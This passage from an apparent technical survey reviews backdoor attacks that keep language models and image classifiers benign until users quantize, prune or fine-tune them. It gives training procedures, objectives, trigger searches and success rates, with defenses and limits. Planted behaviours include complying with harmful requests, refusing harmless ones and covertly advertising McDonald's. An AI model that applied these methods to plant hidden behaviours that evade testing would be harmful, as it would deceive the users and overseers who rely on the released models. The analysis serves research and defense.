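| Model and behavior | Full precision | 8-bit (LLM.int8()) | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B mentions McDonald's | 0% | 96.0% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B refuses harmless requests | 0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
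| Qwen2.5-7B helps with harmful requests | 0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 75.3% |

The attack worked in eight of nine cases and failed completely in one model under FP4. This may be partly because FP4 can represent a value at about 0.5% of the scale. Small weights next to an outlier can round to this value instead of zero and so keep their signs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because FP4 activated the attack in the other two models.

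The 8-bit results are notable because finer steps make weights harder to erase. At 8 bits, an outlier of 4.0 gives a step of about 0.03, so a weight of 0.05 would not be rounded to zero. To erase the same weights as at 4 bits, the attacker needs an outlier about 18 times as large. But one outlier at 8 bits can affect a whole row of weights.

Large outliers may also make the attack easier to find. An interval attack usually moves each weight by less than one rounding step, whereas an outlier of 4.0 among weights near 0.05 is 80 times the size of its neighbors. Ordinary language models also contain some unusually large weights, so a defender would need to compare the suspect model with a clean one of the same design. Benchmarks give a weaker signal, because a user might attribute a drop of a few points to ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the attacked Qwen2.5-3B scored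 60.8% before quantization, and the clean model scored 65.5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 59.9% and 62.3%.

Outlier injection works across many quantization methods, but it depends on weights sharing a scale, which pruning doesn't require. This explains why it almost never worked when Zhan and colleagues tested it against Wanda pruning. They also describe it as hard to extend to other kinds of transformation because it needs four specialized training steps that depend on one another, though they later used its outliers as a starting point for a broader attack. Adding random noise to the weights before quantization often disrupts interval attacks but does little against outlier injection.

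### Stronger and longer-lasting interval attacks

*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the intervals but changes the training. It uses contrastive training, which teaches a model to prefer one kind of answer over another instead of only showing it examples to imitate. The attacker first trains the model to favor harmful answers at every precision, then reverses that preference in full precision, using projected gradient descent to keep the quantized model harmful. The attack targets the same three quantization methods as the 2024 attack.

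*Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong, Li and Guo, 2025) considers a user who fine-tunes the model before quantizing it. Its attack, Q-Misalign, produces a model that refuses harmful requests in full precision and complies with them after quantization. Fine-tuning threatens any attack based on intervals, because the user's training does nothing to keep weights inside them. In the earlier example, moving the weight from 0.44 to 0.445 would change how LLM.int8() rounds it. The malicious behavior must therefore persist even when many weights round differently. According to Seo and colleagues, Q-Misalign persists after further adaptation.

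Seo and colleagues also compared these attacks on four small language models, without fine-tuning them before quantization. The ranges below show the lowest and highest success rates among the four models, averaged over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4.

| Attack | Mentions McDonald's | Refuses harmless requests | Helps with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval attack from 2024 | 16–38% | 11–21% | 82–89% |
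| Q-Misalign | 17–34% | 13–18% | 78–85% |
| Contrastive attack | 55–99% | 34–100% | 88–92% |

Contrastive training made a large difference for the first two behaviors. For harmful requests, the older attacks already succeeded so often that they left little room for improvement. The comparison doesn't show which attack works best across several quantization methods, because it used a separately prepared model for each one.

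The higher success rates also came with damage that a user could notice. After contrastive training to refuse harmless requests, Llama-3.2-3B scored 56.3% on MMLU in full precision but only 35.7% under NF4, compared with 59.8% for an unattacked model under NF4. The Gemma-2-2B models trained to help with harmful requests once quantized to 4 bits scored about 25% even in full precision, no better than guessing on a four-choice test, so few people would download them. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't make an attack practical, though the damage may partly reflect how Seo and colleagues reproduced the attack.

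Most of this work measures what a model writes. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends quantization attacks to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. People often quantize agents to run them on their own devices. A malicious agent could take harmful actions itself, without anyone acting on its answers.

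## Language models that turn malicious under any of three pruning algorithms

A 2025 attack by Egashira and colleagues produces language models that behave normally as released and turn malicious after magnitude pruning, Wanda or SparseGPT. Attacks on quantization depend on how weights round, but pruning sets some weights to zero, so the attacker has to know which ones it will remove. Tian and colleagues identified these weights in image classifiers by pruning copies of the model throughout training. Egashira and colleagues found that for language models, predicting the weights to be removed once, before training starts, is accurate enough.

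### How the three algorithms score weights

The three algorithms differ in how they score weights, which weights they compare with each other, and what they do with the weights that remain.

| Algorithm | Score of a weight w on input j | Compares weights within | Adjusts the remaining weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w\rvert$ | The whole matrix | No |
| Wanda | $\lvert w\rvert \cdot \lVert x_j\rVert$ | Each row | No |
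| SparseGPT | $w^2 \,/\, [(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}]_{jj}$ | Blocks of 128 columns | Yes |

Here x_j is the vector of values that input j takes on the calibration text, and its norm ‖x_j‖ measures the input's strength. The matrix X holds these vectors for all inputs, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Wanda includes input strength because large language models have a few inputs about 100 times stronger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* that a small weight on one of those inputs can affect the output more than a large weight elsewhere.

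*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) scores each weight by how much the layer's output would change if the algorithm removed that weight and adjusted the others to compensate as well as possible. If two inputs tend to rise and fall together, a weight on one can partly replace a weight on the other, so both get lower scores. If no two inputs overlapped in this way and λ were zero, the SparseGPT score would be the square of the Wanda score, so both algorithms would rank the weights in the same order.

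This example uses a layer with two rows of four weights. The second input has a strength of 1.5 and the others have a strength of 1. The third and fourth inputs have a correlation of 0.6, which multiplies the SparseGPT scores of their weights by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The weights that each algorithm removes at 50% sparsity are in bold.

| Row | Weight | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
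| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| 1 | −0.30 | **0.30** | 0.45 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 0.10 | **0.10** | **0.10** | **0.006** |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | **0.44** | **0.124** |
| 2 | 0.05 | **0.05** | **0.05** | **0.003** |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.810 |
| 2 | −0.20 | **0.20** | **0.20** | **0.026** |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.160 |

All three algorithms remove the weights 0.05, 0.10 and −0.20. They differ only in the fourth weight they remove, which is close to the cutoff. An attacker who needs weights that all three will remove should therefore choose from the very bottom of the ranking. A very strong input can still keep Wanda and SparseGPT from removing a small weight, but few inputs are that strong.

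Zhan and colleagues found similar agreement in real models. In one layer of Qwen3-4B and one of Llama-3.1-8B, the weights removed by Wanda or SparseGPT overlapped by 91–94% with those removed by magnitude pruning. The researchers later used magnitude pruning as a stand-in for the other two.

SparseGPT's adjustment also matters for the attack because it keeps some of a removed weight's effect in the model. When SparseGPT removes −0.20 from the second row, it changes the neighboring 0.50 to 0.38, because the fourth input can make up for 60% of the third input's effect.

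### Planting a behavior and cancelling it

The attack has three steps:

1. Estimate. The attacker calculates Wanda scores for the original model and uses them to predict what all three algorithms will remove.
2. Plant. The attacker trains the model to behave maliciously but changes only the top-scoring half of the weights, which pruning will probably keep.
3. Cancel. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, this time changing only the lowest-scoring 1% or 5% of the weights, which pruning will probably remove.

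In both training steps, a penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original model's. The released model contains the planted behavior and the correction that hides it. Pruning deletes the correction, much as quantization does in the outlier attack.

Each cancelling weight is tiny, but 1% of a model with 8 billion parameters is tens of millions of weights, which together can change the model's behavior considerably.

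### How many weights to use for the correction

If the attacker uses fewer weights for the correction, pruning is more likely to remove all of them, because they can all start with very low scores. Training the correction tends to raise those scores. At 20% sparsity, a weight that starts in the bottom 1% can rise past almost a fifth of all weights and still be removed, while one that starts at the tenth percentile can rise past only about half as many. But a smaller set may not be able to cancel the malicious behavior well enough to hide it completely.

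The best share of weights to change depends on the behavior. When Egashira and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests, changing 1% of the weights was generally enough to make the unpruned model refuse again, and changing 10% noticeably weakened the attack after pruning. When they planted refusals of harmless requests, they had to change at least 5% to hide the behavior. They suggest that refusing harmful requests is easy to restore because the original model had already learned it, while giving a useful answer is a more complex task.

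A larger correction reduced mentions of McDonald's, the third behavior, both before and after pruning. Hiding this behavior better before pruning therefore makes the attack less successful afterward. In the main experiments, the correction used 5% of the weights for the first two behaviors and 1% for McDonald's. The share of weights carrying the planted behavior mattered less, although a larger share increased mentions of McDonald's before and after pruning.

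### Results on five models

The experiments covered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each behavior, Egashira and colleagues prepared one version of each model and pruned it in seven ways. They left out magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity because it damages even unattacked models too badly. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates (ASR) among the five models.

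| Pruning | Helps with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Mentions McDonald's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–9.3% | 0.5–2.1% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Magnitude, 20% | 89.3–95.7% | 92.7–97.0% | 61.5–94.3% |
| Wanda, 20% | 87.3–96.3% | 91.1–95.2% | 27.3–75.5% |
| Wanda, 50% | 80.7–93.0% | 95.5–98.4% | 96.6–99.5% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 63.7–79.7% | 63.2–98.8% | 62.5–96.1% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 22.0–92.7% | 25.1–78.8% | 1.7–24.9% |
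| SparseGPT, 50% | 36.0–89.3% | 44.6–98.7% | 9.4–62.1% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 19.3–70.7% | 18.7–57.7% | 4.7–34.7% |

The paper's headline figures, which come from Qwen, Llama and OLMo, are 95.7% for harmful requests, 98.7% for refusals and 99.5% for McDonald's. Mistral and Gemma had slightly higher figures on the first two.

The attack was much less reliable under SparseGPT. At 20% sparsity, the attacked Llama helped with 93.3% of harmful requests after pruning with Wanda but only 22.0% after pruning with SparseGPT. When pruned with SparseGPT's 2:4 pattern, Llama mentioned McDonald's in 4.7% of its answers.

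Pruning alone can also make a model less safe, which accounts for some of the compliance with harmful requests. After SparseGPT 2:4 pruning, Llama helped with 18.7% of harmful requests without the attack and 19.3% with it, while Mistral helped with 62.3% without the attack and 55.7% with it. The attack added almost nothing in those two cases. The other two behaviors are clearer evidence of an attack, because no unattacked model refused more than 8.7% of harmless requests or mentioned McDonald's in more than 0.1% of its answers after any of the seven kinds of pruning.

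Before pruning, the attacked models often scored as safer than the originals. The original Mistral helped with 43.7% of harmful requests, compared with 6.7% for the attacked version. The attacked models' average scores on five general benchmarks stayed within four points of the originals, although the Qwen model designed to comply with harmful requests after pruning fell from 80.1% to 68.5% on GSM8K, a test of school math.

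Egashira and colleagues also attacked two larger Qwen models without adjusting their settings. The attack remained strong under magnitude pruning but weakened under SparseGPT. The table shows the results at 20% sparsity for harmful requests.

| Model | No pruning | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 95.7% | 93.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.7% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
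| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 19.0% |

The practical risk depends on how heavily people prune. Without an attack, Llama's average benchmark score was 67.3% before pruning and 67.6% after Wanda removed 20% of the weights. It dropped to 44.8% at 50% sparsity and to 22.1% with the 2:4 pattern, where few people would want to use the model. The results at 20% are the most relevant to someone who needs a good model, but removing so few weights saves little memory.

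Pruning also seems to have become less popular. According to the documentation page *What is LLM Compressor?*, vLLM's compression toolkit no longer supports sparse compression, including the 2:4 pattern, because it lacked hardware support and user interest. The page still lists SparseGPT among the toolkit's algorithms, and people can prune models with other software.

### Predicting the weights was not the main difficulty

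The attacker scored the original model using general web text, while the simulated user pruned the attacked model using Wikipedia text. Pruning still removed more than 99% of the cancelling weights in most cases. The main exceptions were SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern, which removed 91–94%, and OLMo, for which most settings removed 95–99%.

The likely reason for most of the attack's weak results under SparseGPT is that SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to reproduce the unpruned model's outputs. The unpruned model behaves well, so the adjustment can restore part of the correction that pruning deleted. Inaccurate predictions of which weights would be pruned can't explain most of these results. At 20% sparsity, Wanda and SparseGPT both removed 99.7% of the weights that hid Llama's compliance with harmful requests, yet the attack's success rate was 93.3% under Wanda and 22.0% under SparseGPT.

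This adjustment doesn't protect every model. At 20% sparsity, SparseGPT removed only 95.6% of OLMo's cancelling weights, but OLMo still helped with 92.7% of harmful requests. The adjustment may restore more of the correction in some models than in others, and the experiments don't explain why.

Calibration data made little difference with Wanda. The attack on Qwen succeeded more than 70% of the time whether the user calibrated with Wikipedia text, math problems or Open Platypus, a collection of reasoning tasks. With SparseGPT, math problems usually gave results similar to Wikipedia text, but Open Platypus often weakened the attack. At 50% sparsity, it lowered refusals of harmless requests from 67.8% to 28.3%. Users therefore can't rely on an unusual calibration set to prevent the attack.

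### Defenses during pruning

Egashira and colleagues tested two changes to the pruning process on models that had been prepared to help with harmful requests after pruning. The first was to calibrate on harmful requests paired with refusals instead of on Wikipedia text. The second was to put 5% of the weights back after pruning at 50%, in the hope of restoring the correction. They tried this with exactly the weights that the attacker had used for the correction, and then with the 5% that had the lowest scores in the released model, which a user could identify without the attacker's help. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each pruned model helped with.

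| Model | Pruning | No defense | Safety calibration | Attacker's weights restored | Lowest-scoring weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SparseGPT | 36.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama | Wanda | 92.3% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 35.7% |
| OLMo | SparseGPT | 89.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 54.7% |
| OLMo | Wanda | 80.7% | 86.7% | 5.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen | SparseGPT | 86.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 34.0% |
| Qwen | Wanda | 93.0% | 90.3% | 14.0% | 75.3% |

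Safety calibration almost eliminated the attack under SparseGPT but had little effect under Wanda. This fits how the algorithms use the calibration text, which consisted of refusals. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to preserve the model's outputs on that text. Wanda uses the text only to decide which weights to remove, and it still removed the correction. The defense also lowered the average benchmark score by about 3.6 points under SparseGPT and 0.9 under Wanda.

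Restoring the weights the attacker had trained to cancel the malicious behavior worked for both algorithms, which confirms that those weights were hiding it. Restoring the lowest-scoring weights in the released model was much less effective, because the attacker's training had raised the scores of the cancelling weights and other weights now scored lowest.

A user might do better with a copy of the model from before the attack. The original models in these experiments were all public, so a user who knew which one the attacker had started from could have scored its weights and probably found most of the right ones. That wouldn't be possible if the attacker had trained the model from scratch and never published a clean version.

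### Fine-tuning or quantizing the pruned model

Some users fine-tune a pruned model to recover lost quality, keeping the removed weights at zero. Egashira and colleagues did this with the Qwen model that helped with harmful requests after 2:4 pruning. Training on general instructions improved its benchmark scores but did not remove the malicious behavior. When they mixed in an equal amount of safety data, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after five training steps, and benchmark scores improved about as much as with general instructions alone.

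In both this test and the one with safety calibration, the defender had unusually suitable data, because the harmful requests and refusals came from the same dataset that the attacker had used to plant and hide the behavior. A user who didn't know what the attacker had planted would have to guess which examples to include, and refusals of harmful requests might not fix a model trained to advertise McDonald's.

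Quantizing Qwen after 2:4 pruning, either to 8-bit floating point or to 4 bits with GPTQ, didn't remove the attack either. GPTQ reduced compliance with harmful requests from 76.7% to 69.3% after pruning with Wanda, but increased it from 50.7% to 64.7% after pruning with SparseGPT. Across all three behaviors, the success rate after quantization was between 85% and 128% of the rate before.

Quantizing the released model without pruning it first barely activates the attack, probably because rounding mostly preserves both the planted behavior and its correction. Once pruning has deleted the correction, quantization largely preserves the planted behavior, as it would an ordinary learned behavior.

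## Models that turn malicious when the user fine-tunes them

Fine-tuning is harder for an attacker to plan for than quantization or pruning because it depends so much on the user's choices. The user picks the training data, number of steps, learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and decides whether to train all the weights or only an adapter. Each combination of choices produces different final weights, and no simple calculation gives a range that covers them all.

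The user's training can also work against the attacker, because it pushes the model toward good answers on the user's data and so tends to suppress any hidden behavior that makes those answers worse. A persistent backdoor only has to survive this training, whereas a fine-tuning-activated attack depends on it to bring out a behavior that the user's data doesn't contain.

### Early attacks on image classifiers

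*Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) plants backdoors that stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the classifier on clean images. The attacker trains the model so that the gradients from clean images carry as much information as possible about the gradients that would teach the backdoor, so fine-tuning on clean images partly teaches the backdoor too. The attacker alternates this with training on triggered images with their correct labels, which hides the backdoor. The attack requires images similar to the user's. On handwritten digits, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.2% before fine-tuning and 98.2% after fine-tuning on 100 clean images. In a targeted version, only one kind of data activated the backdoor. ASR was 99.8% after fine-tuning on digits with a white border and 0.4% after fine-tuning on ordinary digits, so someone who fine-tuned a test copy on ordinary digits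 would have missed the backdoor.

Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, used a simpler method. They planted an ordinary backdoor, then suppressed it by training only some of the layers, so that later fine-tuning would disturb that suppression. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was at most 0.6% before fine-tuning and 49–94% afterward, although it was sometimes below 10% when the user fine-tuned more layers.

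### Simulating the user's fine-tuning

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, extended the idea to language models. Their attack, FAB, uses meta-learning, which trains a model so that later training will have a particular effect. Without its weighting constants, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; D(\theta,\theta_{\text{clean}})+L_{\text{mal}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta))+L_{\text{mal}}(\theta+\varepsilon)$$

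Here D measures how far the released model's predictions differ from a clean model's, ft(θ) is the weights after simulated fine-tuning, ε is random noise, and L_mal is the malicious loss, as before. Each step of the attacker's training goes as follows:

1. Compare the current model with the clean one, and compute the gradient of the difference.
2. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 50 steps on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers.
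3. Compute the gradient of the malicious loss at the copy's fine-tuned weights.
4. Add noise to another copy of the current weights, and compute the gradient of the malicious loss there.
5. Use all three gradients to update the original weights, and discard the copies.

This training moves the model toward weights that behave normally but are close to weights that don't. The noise stands in for the changes made by fine-tuning recipes the attacker didn't simulate.

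Step 3 takes a shortcut. The attacker wants to know how to change the original weights, but the gradient describes how to change the fine-tuned ones. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{mal}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)) = J^{\top}\,\nabla L_{\text{mal}}(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$$

where J is a matrix that records how much each final weight would change if each starting weight changed slightly. For one plain gradient step of size η, J is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H holds the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. For 50 steps, it is the product of 50 such matrices. A model with a billion weights would have a J with a billion rows and columns. The attacker wouldn't need to write it out, but they would have to work backward through all 50 steps.

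FAB replaces J with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that a small change to a starting weight passes through fine-tuning unchanged. Suppose a model has one weight, w = 1, and its fine-tuning loss is ½(w − 2)². One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.1. If the weight had started 0.01 higher, it would have ended 0.009 higher, so J is 0.9. If the malicious loss has a gradient of −0.4 at 1.1, the exact gradient for the starting weight is −0.36, while FAB uses −0.4. Both are negative, so the attacker would raise the weight in either case.

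The approximation can get worse over many steps. In this example, 50 steps would bring the weight close to 2 from almost any starting point, and J would shrink to about 0.005. Earlier research on meta-learning found that the approximation still works in practice, and the results for FAB are consistent with that. After the user fine-tuned on medical questions, ASR was 0.5% with one simulated step and 40.1% with 50.

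### Results on small language models

The simulated user fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on one of four datasets. The table gives the ASR for each attacked model, with the figure for an unattacked model in parentheses.

| Behavior | Model | Before fine-tuning | General instructions (Alpaca) | Code | Math | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions McDonald's | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% (0%) | 0.1% (0.1%) | 11.3% (0%) | 27.5% (0%) | 48.3% (0%) |
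| Mentions McDonald's | Phi-2 | 0.3% (0%) | 0.6% (0%) | 47.2% (0%) | 65.3% (0%) | 43.8% (0%) |
| Helps with harmful requests | Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2% (13.9%) | 51.5% (10.6%) | 82.8% (32.6%) | 93.0% (19.8%) | 73.6% (8.8%) |
| Helps with harmful requests | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% (4.4%) | 55.5% (11.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) | 94.7% (24.2%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |
| Refuses harmless requests | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8% (2.8%) | 2.0% (4.0%) | 0.7% (0.4%) | 25.2% (3.1%) | not tested |
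| Refuses harmless requests | Phi-2 | 4.6% (2.6%) | 6.0% (5.6%) | 8.7% (0.5%) | 21.7% (6.3%) | not tested |

The attack worked best at making models comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning itself contributed to this, since coding data alone raised the unattacked 3B model's compliance from 4.4% to 42.7%. Refusals were the hardest behavior to activate because most fine-tuning data teaches a model to answer.

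Attacked models usually scored somewhat lower on benchmarks than clean ones. On ARC, a set of science questions, the Phi-2 model prepared to mention McDonald's after fine-tuning scored 66.5%, against 76.3% for the clean version. An attacker can also give the model a skill that users want. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a 3B model on Galician, a language that most models handle poorly, and then planted the McDonald's behavior in it. The model scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, against 42% for an ordinary model. After fine-tuning on medical questions, it mentioned McDonald's in 92.3% of its answers.

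Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor that then responds only to a trigger. After fine-tuning on code, one model mentioned McDonald's in 68.1% of its answers when the prompt contained the word "sudo" and in 0.1% when it didn't. A user who tested the fine-tuned model would probably miss this behavior.

### The user's data

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the failures on Alpaca to a conflict between the user's task and the hidden behavior. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains a model to answer general questions directly, which works against both refusals and advertising.

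Another of their experiments suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They prepared the McDonald's attack several times, simulating fine-tuning on a different dataset each time, and it was always least successful when the user trained on the dataset the attacker had simulated. After fine-tuning on medical questions, ASR was 40.1% if the attacker had simulated Alpaca and 2.1% if they had simulated the same medical questions. The user's task and the hidden behavior were the same in both cases, so a conflict between them can't account for the difference, which Gloaguen and colleagues don't explain. An attacker would therefore do better to simulate a general dataset than to try to match the user's data.

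The choice of data can also affect whether fine-tuning accidentally activates an attack. Zhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text activated their attack, which targets other transformations, while fine-tuning on coding data mostly didn't.

### Which recipes activate the attack

Gloaguen and colleagues tested other fine-tuning recipes on the Llama-3.2-1B model prepared to mention McDonald's, changing one setting at a time. The table gives average success rates over five runs. The default recipe trains all the weights for 2,000 steps with the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate that falls steadily from the start. A warm-up raises the learning rate gradually before it falls.

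| Change to the recipe | Medical questions | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Warm-up, then steady decline | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Warm-up, then cosine-shaped decline | 17.4% | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Double the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| One-fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
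| One-tenth of the learning rate | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Adafactor optimizer | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| SGD optimizer | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

These numbers support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that FAB works in most realistic configurations. ASR was above 10% in nine of the 30 combinations, including three that used the default recipe, and below 2% in eleven. Fine-tuning with SGD, the simplest common optimizer, did not activate the attack on any dataset. LoRA did not activate it on code, and doubling the learning rate almost eliminated the behavior on medical questions and math.

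Low rates can still be useful to an attacker. A model that advertises in 4% of its answers does so far more often than an unattacked model, which almost never advertises. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that an attack on a public model is a serious threat even if only some users' fine-tuning activates it.

Other ways of changing the weights activated the same behavior much more reliably. Quantizing the attacked Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits made it mention McDonald's in 91.8% of answers, while 8-bit quantization left the rate at 0.4%. Random noise had almost no effect at the smallest size tested, but at four times that size it raised ASR to 99.1%. The released model therefore seems to behave normally only within a small region around its weights. SGD and low learning rates may not move the weights far enough to leave that region. Other fine-tuning recipes may leave it but also train the model to answer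 normally, which noise and quantization don't do.

The noise term in the attacker's objective helped with some fine-tuning recipes more than others. Without it, the default recipe gave success rates of 10.8% on medical questions, 5.6% on code and 16.9% on math. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the term raised the success rate from 0.8% to 12.0%. But it made little difference for LoRA or SGD. Noise without simulated fine-tuning gave a success rate of only 0.2% on every dataset.

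### Poison-then-Hide

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) attacks vision encoders, which turn images into features that a classifier can use. A user downloads an encoder, adds a classification layer, and trains the whole model on their own images. The attacker doesn't have those images, but knows what kind of task to expect and has a small dataset for it. For example, someone targeting pneumonia detection could collect public chest X-rays.

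The attack has three stages:

1. Choose a trigger. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the clean encoder on their own dataset. They then search for a faint pattern that makes all of these copies give the attacker's label but has no such effect on the original.
2. Poison the encoder. The attacker trains it to do the expected task correctly and to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present. Penalties keep it close to the original encoder.
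3. Hide the backdoor. The attacker trains the encoder until some other label beats the attacker's label by a fixed margin on triggered images.

Leaving out the weighting constants, the search for the trigger δ is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; -\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)\big)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f_k(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

The first term is low when the original model gives the attacker's label t a low probability. The second term averages over the K fine-tuned copies f₁ to f_K and is low when they predict t. Attackers use the same kind of averaging to make adversarial images that still work after random transformations, but they average over transformed images instead of fine-tuned models.

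In tests on photographs of house numbers, a trigger made with one copy was unreliable. Averaging over more copies helped, but there was little improvement beyond five. With five copies, the attack success rate was about 51%, but it dropped to 26% when the attacker had trained the copies too briefly. It was still 58% when the attacker fine-tuned the copies with different methods from the user's, though in only one run.

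The next table shows ASR before and after the user's fine-tuning. For comparison, it includes the 2022 attack and a version of FAB that Jin and colleagues adapted for images. The attacker's and user's images came from the same source but didn't overlap.

| Encoder | User's task | Poison-then-Hide | Hibernated Backdoor | FAB, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 7.2% → 54.1% | 11.7% → 53.8% | 99.9% → 52.3% |
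| ResNet-50 | Aerial scenes | 0.01% → 87.1% | 7.0% → 12.3% | 97.3% → 22.4% |
| CLIP | Aerial scenes | 6.1% → 60.4% | 2.1% → 2.1% | 100% → 2.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Tumor slides | 57.6% → 97.8% | 83.3% → 97.3% | 63.3% → 97.4% |
| CLIP | Tumor slides | 12.9% → 73.3% | 54.7% → 53.1% | 100% → 59.9% |

The tumor task has only two labels, so a trigger with no effect would score about 50%. Poison-then-Hide had a clear advantage on aerial scenes and with CLIP, but not in the other two tests. The adapted FAB usually produced a visible backdoor before fine-tuning. The original did not do this in language models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original.

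The low rates before fine-tuning also need some caution. At that point, the hidden ResNet-50 classified only 2% of aerial scenes correctly, about as well as guessing among 45 classes, so it was not yet usable for the task. But the adapted FAB scored 97% with similarly poor accuracy, so the measurement could still reveal an exposed backdoor.

Some of the effect may come from the trigger itself rather than the poisoned weights. The attacker optimizes the trigger against copies of a clean encoder, so it might partly work as an ordinary adversarial pattern, even on an unpoisoned model. Jin and colleagues compared it with fixed patterns, whose effect fine-tuning largely erased, but they used poisoned encoders throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect depends on the poisoning.

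### New datasets and new tasks

Jin and colleagues also tested the attack on data from a different source. For these tests they used a stricter success rate, the share of images from other classes whose label the trigger changed to the attacker's. In one test, the attacker prepared for one collection of aerial scenes, and the user fine-tuned on another that also had a "parking lot" class. The success rate was 87.5% for ResNet-50, 48.9% for CLIP and 39.7% for a third encoder, DINOv2. In another, the user trained on tumor slides from three hospitals and then classified slides from a fourth. The success rate was 71.8% for ResNet-50 and 40.5% for DINOv2.

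A larger change in the images defeated the attack even though the labels stayed the same. When an encoder prepared for photographs of house numbers was fine-tuned on such photographs, the attack's success rate was 45.2%. When it was fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, the rate was 0.04%, while the classifier was 99.4% accurate. The attack can carry over to a new dataset for a similar task, but Jin and colleagues don't claim that it works on unrelated ones.

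As with FAB, the attack can fail when the user's data includes the attacker's data. In one test on aerial scenes, ASR was 99.7% when the user had none of the images the attacker poisoned, and 0% when the user had all of them with their correct labels.

### How much of the range of recipes these tests cover

The tests cover a small part of what users do. For language models, the detailed tests of fine-tuning recipes used one behavior in one 1-billion-parameter model. They changed one setting at a time, so they don't show how settings interact. A low success rate with LoRA at the default learning rate, for instance, may not hold at the higher rates people often choose. The simulations' computing demands limited Gloaguen and colleagues to models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the results don't show whether the attack gets easier or harder in larger ones.

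The McDonald's results may also understate the risk from other behaviors. Models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on all four datasets, including Alpaca. This behavior might survive more changes to the fine-tuning setup than the McDonald's behavior does, because ordinary fine-tuning already weakens refusals.

Poison-then-Hide tests more datasets than fine-tuning recipes. Its one LoRA run, on images of house numbers, had an ASR of 55.0%, about the same as full fine-tuning. That is better for the attacker than FAB's LoRA result, but it comes from a single small image model.

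Neither study tested the common practice of quantizing a language model to 4 bits and then training a LoRA adapter on top of it. The FAB results give conflicting evidence about what would happen, because 4-bit rounding activated the behavior almost completely, while LoRA training on the full-precision model barely activated it.

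## An adapter that changes its decisions when the base model is quantized

In QHijack-LoRA, an attack by Li, Zhu and colleagues, the attacker publishes only an adapter, rather than a whole model as in the language-model attacks described so far. The user loads the adapter onto a base model from a trusted source and quantizes that base with a tool the attacker hasn't tampered with. The adapter makes correct decisions on the full-precision base, but on the quantized base it makes wrong decisions about one kind of input that the attacker chose.

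Many people run adapters this way. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters and that users often deploy them after only a quick check. The example code on vLLM's *LoRA* page runs separate adapters on base models quantized with AWQ, GPTQ and bitsandbytes, the library behind NF4, FP4 and LLM.int8().

Earlier adapter backdoors also worked on the full-precision base model, so testing the adapter on that model could expose them. The attacker in *AGENTQ* also trained an adapter, but merged it into the base model and published the altered base weights.

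### How an adapter can respond to quantization error

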